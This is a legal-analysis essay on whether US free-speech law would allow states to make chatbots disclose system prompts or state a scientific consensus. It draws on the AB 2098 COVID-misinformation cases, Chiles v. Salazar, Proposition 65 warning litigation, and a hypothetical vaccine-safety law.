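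A law requiring companies to publish their system prompts is a closer case. The disclosure would be the company's own statement about its product, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's replies are speech. Under Bernal's reasoning, that statement would be commercial speech subject to the Central Hudson test, while the law's supporters would ask courts to apply Zauderer. Lawmakers could make the law more likely to survive a challenge by covering only commercial products, allowing companies to withhold security instructions, and letting them publish the prompt on a web page. According to Volokh's analysis, forcing a speaker to insert facts into a newspaper or a fundraising pitch is generally unconstitutional, but a duty to reveal facts separately may often be acceptable. This suggests that requiring the chatbot to recite its instructions at the start of every conversation would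 be riskier.

The law would be harder to defend if legislators said they wanted to expose "woke" or "far-right" developers. In California's case, xAI pointed to language about biased data, but Bernal traced it to a supporter of the bill, not a legislator or the statute. A court that found the same language in the statute might conclude that the state was targeting developers' viewpoints rather than seeking information.

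A neutrality clause in a federal contract will usually be lawful, because the agency is buying a tool and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Under the current federal rules, a vendor can still leave its public chatbot unchanged. The clause would be legally doubtful if it required the vendor to make its public chatbot neutral too, because the government would then be using its money to control speech outside the contract. It would also be doubtful if officials enforced it only against companies whose politics they disliked. A vendor that lost its contract that way would need evidence of the political motive, such as an email or a rival that kept its contract even though its model gave the same answers.

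## How courts treat laws that enforce a scientific or professional consensus

No court appears to have ruled on a law that requires an AI system to state a scientific consensus. The closest precedents are US cases about doctors, counsellors, and companies that had to display health warnings. In each case, a government tried to enforce a view it regarded as settled and was sued by people who disputed the view or didn't want to repeat it.

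### California's law on COVID-19 misinformation

In 2022 California passed AB 2098, which made it unprofessional conduct for doctors to give their patients misinformation about COVID-19. Doctors who broke the law could lose their licences. The law applied only to treatment or advice for a doctor's own patients, so a doctor could still criticise vaccines on television. To count as misinformation, a statement had to be false and "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". The standard of care is the skill, knowledge and care that a competent practitioner would show in similar circumstances.

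Two federal judges in California reached opposite conclusions about the law within a month. In December 2022, in *Mark McDonald et al. v. Kristina D. Lawson et al* (2022), Judge Fred Slaughter of the Central District refused to block it. He read the definition as requiring the state to prove three separate things: that the information was demonstrably false, that it contradicted an existing consensus, and that a competent colleague would not have given it. On his reading, the state could not punish anyone if the consensus was unclear, because there would be no consensus to contradict.

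Slaughter also rejected the doctors' free-speech claim. He treated advice to a patient as part of medical treatment, so in his view the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. California therefore needed only a rational reason for the law. He relied on appeals court rulings that had upheld bans on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity.

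In January 2023 Judge William Shubb of the Eastern District blocked the state from enforcing the law against a different group of plaintiffs. They included the California chapter of Children's Health Defense, an organisation that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. then chaired. Shubb found in *Høeg v. Newsom* (2023) that the definition was probably too vague. A law is unconstitutionally vague if a reasonable person can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no standard for enforcing it. AB 2098 left these questions open:

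- Who decides whether a consensus exists?
- Whose agreement counts: practising doctors, researchers, professional bodies or health officials?
- Do they have to agree within California, across the United States or worldwide?
- How many of them have to agree, and how recently?
- Where should a doctor look to find out?

Judges had given no consistent answer either. Shubb found opinions that took the consensus from federal agencies, California's own health department, US and international professional bodies, and individual studies. California's lawyers replied that some claims are plainly settled, for example that apples contain sugar or that a virus causes measles. Shubb answered that the law was about COVID-19, and that scientists had repeatedly changed their conclusions about it. At the hearing, the state's lawyer declined to say what specific conduct the law might forbid.

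Shubb didn't think the rest of the definition helped. He called it "grammatically incoherent" because nothing shows how the phrase about consensus relates to the phrase about the standard of care. He also found it hard to imagine a medical board regarding a claim as settled and yet not true. The board would use the consensus to decide what was false, so the requirement that the information be false wouldn't protect a doctor who was right when the consensus was wrong.

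Shubb's objection is stronger for a new disease than for science in general. Researchers can measure agreement, as Vickers and colleagues did in their survey on the cause of COVID-19, and legislators could have answered most of his questions in the text of the law, though each answer would have affected what the law enforced. For example, defining the consensus as whatever the CDC recommended would have given doctors a clear rule, but the law would then have enforced the CDC's official position.

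Neither ruling binds later courts. Bloomberg Law's *Court Tosses California Doctors’ Covid Disinformation Suit* (2024) explains that California repealed the law in 2023 through SB 815. According to HLLI, a legal group that represented two other doctors, legislators added the repeal to this medical board bill in the last hours of the session. In *McDonald v. Lawson* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ordered the lower courts to dismiss two of the cases as moot, and Shubb dismissed his own that April. No appeals court decided whether a state may discipline a doctor for contradicting a scientific consensus.

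### A counsellor and the standard of care

In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the reasoning Slaughter had relied on. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, had challenged a 2019 state law against conversion therapy for minors. The law forbids "any practice or treatment" that attempts to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but it expressly allows counsellors to offer acceptance and support. Chiles uses only talk therapy, and some of her clients want to reduce same-sex attraction. She didn't object to the law's ban on physical methods such as electric shocks.

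Eight of the nine justices sided with Chiles in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint because it let a counsellor help a client accept being gay but not help one who wanted to change. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment, but Gorsuch replied that a state can't turn speech into conduct by renaming it. He allowed that a law may restrict speech closely tied to a separate unlawful act, such as an offer to sell contraband, and that it may burden expression for reasons unrelated to the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone burning a flag.

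Colorado also argued that states have always been able to forbid substandard care. Gorsuch answered that, by this reasoning, a state could have punished counsellors for affirming their gay clients in 1952, when the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. He accepted that the standard of care describes the profession's current view, but denied that it could limit what practitioners "may say tomorrow".

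The example shows that a professional consensus can be badly wrong, but not that patients are safer when each practitioner may depart from it. Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent centred on this point. She wrote that medicine requires "competence, not debate", a phrase she borrowed from the legal scholar Robert Post. Patients consult professionals because they cannot judge the treatments themselves. Doctors who think the standard is wrong can argue against it in journals and speeches, and if they persuade their colleagues, legislators can change the law.

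Jackson also argued that every standard of care favors some viewpoints over others. She thought nobody would object if a state required its doctors to discourage smoking and forbade them to encourage it. A state may also stop a dietitian from telling a patient with anorexia to eat less. If viewpoint discrimination is almost always unconstitutional, she couldn't see how such rules would survive when the care consists of talking.

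Jackson's approach would also limit officials. She would treat a state rule that departed substantially from what the medical community believes as evidence that the state was trying to suppress speech. Suppose a state ordered paediatricians to tell parents that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, as the CDC's page now states. Jackson could object that the order conflicts with the medical consensus. Gorsuch could object, whatever the profession thought, that the state was prescribing a view. His approach gives more protection when officials and the profession are both mistaken, but it also protects more practitioners who are wrong.

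Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority because the law favoured one side. She added that a ban on affirming therapy would fail for the same reason. But she thought a law regulating the content of medical speech without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question, which the Court didn't need to answer. She suggested that Jackson's list of threatened laws contained several examples. That list includes rules against guaranteeing a cure and exercising undue influence over a client.

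The majority distinguished Colorado's law from some older rules on medical speech. Gorsuch wrote that informed-consent laws usually survive because the doctor's explanation accompanies a physical procedure that would be an assault without consent, and because the required facts are usually undisputed. Malpractice law leaves more room for speech than a law that punishes the words alone, because the patient has to prove that a breach of the standard of care caused an injury. A patient can also sometimes agree to unorthodox treatment. Jackson still warned that talk-based care might become "effectively unregulatable", even through malpractice suits.

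If California passed AB 2098 again, the state could no longer defend it by arguing that advice is merely part of treatment. A doctor could tell a patient that the COVID-19 vaccine was safe but could risk their licence by saying it was unsafe, which looks like viewpoint discrimination. Requiring the information to be false might not make the law constitutional, because the Supreme Court has refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected speech. The state would have a stronger case if an unvaccinated patient had died after relying on the doctor's advice, but then the family could sue for malpractice without AB 2098.

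### Warnings about disputed science

AB 2098 and Colorado's law restricted what professionals could say. Warning-label laws require companies to say something, so they are closer to a rule that a chatbot must state a consensus. Courts apply the lenient Zauderer standard to these laws only if the warning is purely factual and uncontroversial.

Several of the disputes come from Proposition 65, which California's voters approved in 1986. The state lists chemicals that certain scientific bodies have identified as carcinogens. A business must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, usually by stating that the chemical is "known to the State of California to cause cancer". A business that fails to warn faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A business doesn't have to warn people if it can prove that lifetime exposure at the level in question would cause no more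 than one case of cancer per 100,000 people.

In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", which required California to add it to its Proposition 65 list. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and several foreign regulators disagreed with IARC, partly because they assess different things. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. Regulators also assess risk, the likelihood of cancer at the levels people actually encounter. But the EPA had concluded that glyphosate was not a hazard either, so it and IARC also disagreed about the evidence.

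The Ninth Circuit struck down the glyphosate warning by two votes to one in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). Judge Consuelo Callahan found the word "known" misleading because it has a legal meaning that shoppers would not guess. She also considered the warning controversial, because both sides agreed there was no scientific consensus that glyphosate causes cancer. The state therefore had to meet a stricter test and failed, partly because it could have published the information itself.

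California had also offered a milder warning, which reported IARC's classification and added that the EPA had reached the opposite conclusion. The majority rejected that too, because the overall message was still that glyphosate is unsafe. Judge Mary Schroeder objected in dissent that her colleagues had judged the message without asking whether the words were accurate. Her point matters for chatbots, because attributing claims to their sources is one of the easier ways to describe a dispute fairly. But a report of the dispute looks like a reason to worry when it is printed on a bottle of weedkiller under the word "caution", whereas the same sentences would simply answer the question if someone asked a chatbot what scientists think of glyphosate.

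California had more agencies on its side over acrylamide, a chemical that forms when people fry, roast or bake foods such as potatoes. IARC, the EPA and the US National Toxicology Program regard it as a probable or likely human carcinogen, mainly because it causes tumours in rats and mice. The evidence from human studies is less clear. An epidemiologist working for the California Chamber of Commerce reviewed 62 of them and found none showing that acrylamide in food raises the risk of cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration said in 2024 that the risk to people was unclear.

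In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), the state argued that nobody seriously disputed that acrylamide is a probable carcinogen. The federal court for the Eastern District of California nevertheless found the required cancer warnings misleading and controversial, and permanently barred the state from enforcing the requirement for acrylamide in food. The agencies had mostly agreed about the hazard, but a shopper would read the label as a statement about the danger of eating crisps.

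The court noted that one of the Chamber's experts had worked with organisations that the food industry helps to fund. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, but if disagreement among experts is enough to make a warning controversial under the legal test, companies have a reason to pay for disagreement, as tobacco companies did for decades. Judges can guard against this only by examining the evidence behind each opinion, which they are not trained to do.

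Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled on two more sets of warnings in March 2024. A Texas law required pornographic websites to announce, among other things, that pornography "is proven to harm human brain development". The judges kept the warnings blocked because the claims were too contentious. Two weeks later they upheld a federal rule that put text and pictures about the effects of smoking on cigarette packs. They found these warnings factual and uncontroversial, although many of the pictures are unpleasant. (A Texas judge later postponed the cigarette rule because the agency had changed the list of warnings that Congress wrote, which has nothing to do with free speech.)

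| Warning | Evidence for it | Result on free speech |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate causes cancer | One international agency says "probably", and most regulators disagree | Struck down |
| Acrylamide in food causes cancer | Several agencies find a hazard, mainly from animal studies | Struck down |
| Pornography harms brain development | Researchers dispute it | Blocked |
| Smoking causes cancer and other diseases | Decades of consistent studies in people | Upheld |

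The courts' decisions follow the strength of the evidence quite closely, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to require a statement of well-established science. But in the cigarette case, the Fifth Circuit added that even a true statement can be controversial if its subject is part of a current political dispute. Vaccination is part of such a dispute, although smoking no longer is.

### A draft law on vaccine safety

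Suppose that a state passed a law with one operative sentence:

> A chatbot shall state the scientific consensus on vaccine safety when asked.

A developer would first have to work out what the consensus was, and would face all of Shubb's questions. "Vaccine safety" covers some claims that are much more settled than others. Researchers broadly agree that vaccines do not cause autism. They also agree that some COVID-19 vaccines can cause inflammation of the heart in young men, but their estimates of how often this happens vary with the vaccine, the dose and the study. A developer could be fairly sure how to comply on autism, but might not know which estimate of the heart inflammation rate the state would accept.

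Legislators could remove the vagueness by naming an authority. If they had named the CDC, chatbots would have had to change their answer about autism when the agency edited its page. If they named the American Academy of Pediatrics, a private association would in effect write the state's rule. Legislators could instead set a threshold, such as 95% agreement in a survey. But even the claim that a virus causes COVID-19 fell short of 95% in the survey by Vickers and colleagues, so a chatbot might have no duty to state some very secure findings.

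A court would also ask whether the required statement was uncontroversial. The evidence that vaccines don't cause autism is much closer to the evidence on smoking than to the evidence on glyphosate. But a developer could point to the political argument over vaccines and cite the CDC's web page as evidence that an agency disagrees. A judge should give that page little weight, because it relies on a standard of certainty that no study can meet. Still, a federal official could make a state's disclosure law harder to defend just by changing what an agency's website says.

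The state might not even be able to rely on the Zauderer standard, because courts have mostly applied it to advertising and product labels, and a chatbot's answer to a question about vaccines is neither. If a court treated the answer as fully protected speech, the state would have to show that nothing less intrusive would work. Publishing its own vaccine information or running its own chatbot would be an obvious alternative.

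The law's supporters could answer with Kagan's distinction. The draft doesn't name a conclusion, so a chatbot would have to report whatever scientists currently believe. It also doesn't silence anyone, because a developer could add that it disagrees with the consensus. On this reading, the law would be much milder than Colorado's, which barred Chiles from offering one side at all.

This is probably the best defence of the draft, but it has weaknesses. The newspaper in *Tornillo* was also free to answer the candidates whose replies Florida made it print, and the Supreme Court still struck that law down. Legislators who single out vaccines, but not nuclear power or genetically modified crops, presumably want people to reach a particular conclusion. Kagan was writing about speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices, so her suggestion helps only if a chatbot is enough like a doctor.

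### Doctor or publisher

Jackson's dissent contains a useful definition for this comparison. She describes professional medical speech as speech within a relationship between a professional and a patient, on matters within the professional's expertise, for the purpose of providing care. Applied to chatbots, her definition gives different results for different uses:

| Use | Relationship with a patient | Purpose | Closer to |
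|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks a general chatbot whether vaccines cause autism | None | Information | A publisher |
| A parent describes a child's allergies to a general chatbot and asks whether a vaccine is safe | Doubtful | Partly care | Unclear |
| A clinic's chatbot reads the child's records and advises the parent | Yes, through the clinic | Care | A doctor |

The draft law treats all three alike, so it would regulate the student's conversation as strictly as the clinic's advice. After *Chiles*, showing that a chatbot resembles a doctor helps a state less, because doctors have nearly the same speech rights as everyone else. The resemblance matters mainly for malpractice and informed consent, which both concern the care of a particular person.

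There is a good argument that chatbots giving medical advice should meet a professional standard anyway. Jackson's point about patients applies even more strongly to someone asking a chatbot about symptoms at night, who may have nobody else to ask. It seems odd to hold doctors to a standard of care but not a company that offers its chatbot as a substitute for one. A chatbot's mistakes can also affect more people, because it can answer more patients in a day than a doctor sees in a career, and even the best model in the NOHARM study gave some potentially dangerous responses.

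Opponents can reply that scale also magnifies a mistake in the standard. Suppose a standard is wrong about 5% of treatments. If a patient consults two doctors who depart from it independently, and each is wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. Two chatbots that must follow the standard will both be wrong in 5% of cases, and the second opinion will never catch the error. Real doctors share textbooks, so the difference would be smaller, but a legal duty to follow one consensus would remove whatever independence remained.

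Jackson's answer to Gorsuch is also less convincing for chatbots. She could tell doctors to take their dissent to journals and conferences because doctors have a separate professional role outside their work with patients. The same chatbot may advise a patient and help a researcher look for flaws in the standard. A rule that made it repeat the consensus to both would interfere with the research that corrects mistakes in that consensus.

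The argument for a professional standard is therefore strongest for products sold for patient care and for questions where a careless answer can quickly injure someone. A medical chatbot should not recommend ten times the right dose for a child, and it should tell a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. Competent doctors hardly disagree about either, and a court could compare the chatbot's answer with what a doctor would have said. The argument is weaker for a general opinion about vaccine policy, where the harm is harder to trace and the answer may involve values.

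### Narrower rules that might survive

A state that wants chatbots to give accurate information about vaccines has better options than the draft, such as making companies liable when a medical chatbot's careless answer injures a user. Like malpractice law, such a rule would require proof of injury and cause, and the court would hear expert evidence about one answer instead of adopting an official list of truths. But the rule would not cover false answers that misinformed users without harming them, and proving that a chatbot caused someone to catch measles could be very difficult.

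A state could also tie a required disclosure to a medical procedure. If a pharmacy used an automated system to approve vaccinations, a law could require the system to explain the known risks and benefits before the injection. That would be close to informed consent, which Gorsuch distinguished from Colorado's law. The state would still need to choose the required content carefully. Federal law already requires health workers to hand out information sheets written by the CDC before many vaccinations, and if the system recited those sheets, its statements would change whenever the CDC revised them. A state could instead require the system to give the recorded rates of particular side effects, which are easier to check against published studies.

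The narrowest alternative would replace the draft's single sentence with one about the product:

> A company that sells a chatbot for medical advice shall disclose which clinical guidelines, if any, the chatbot follows.

This version doesn't require anyone to define the consensus. The company would state a fact about its own product, much as California makes developers list their sources of training data. The words "if any" would allow it to follow no guidelines. A parent could learn that one chatbot follows the American Academy of Pediatrics and another follows the CDC. If a company named the academy but had instructed its chatbot to contradict the academy's vaccine schedule, the state could prove the deception from the company's records, without asking a judge to rule on vaccines.

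An anti-vaccine organisation could comply with the law by disclosing that its chatbot follows the organisation's own advice. The chatbot could still tell parents that vaccines cause autism, but they would know whose advice they were getting.
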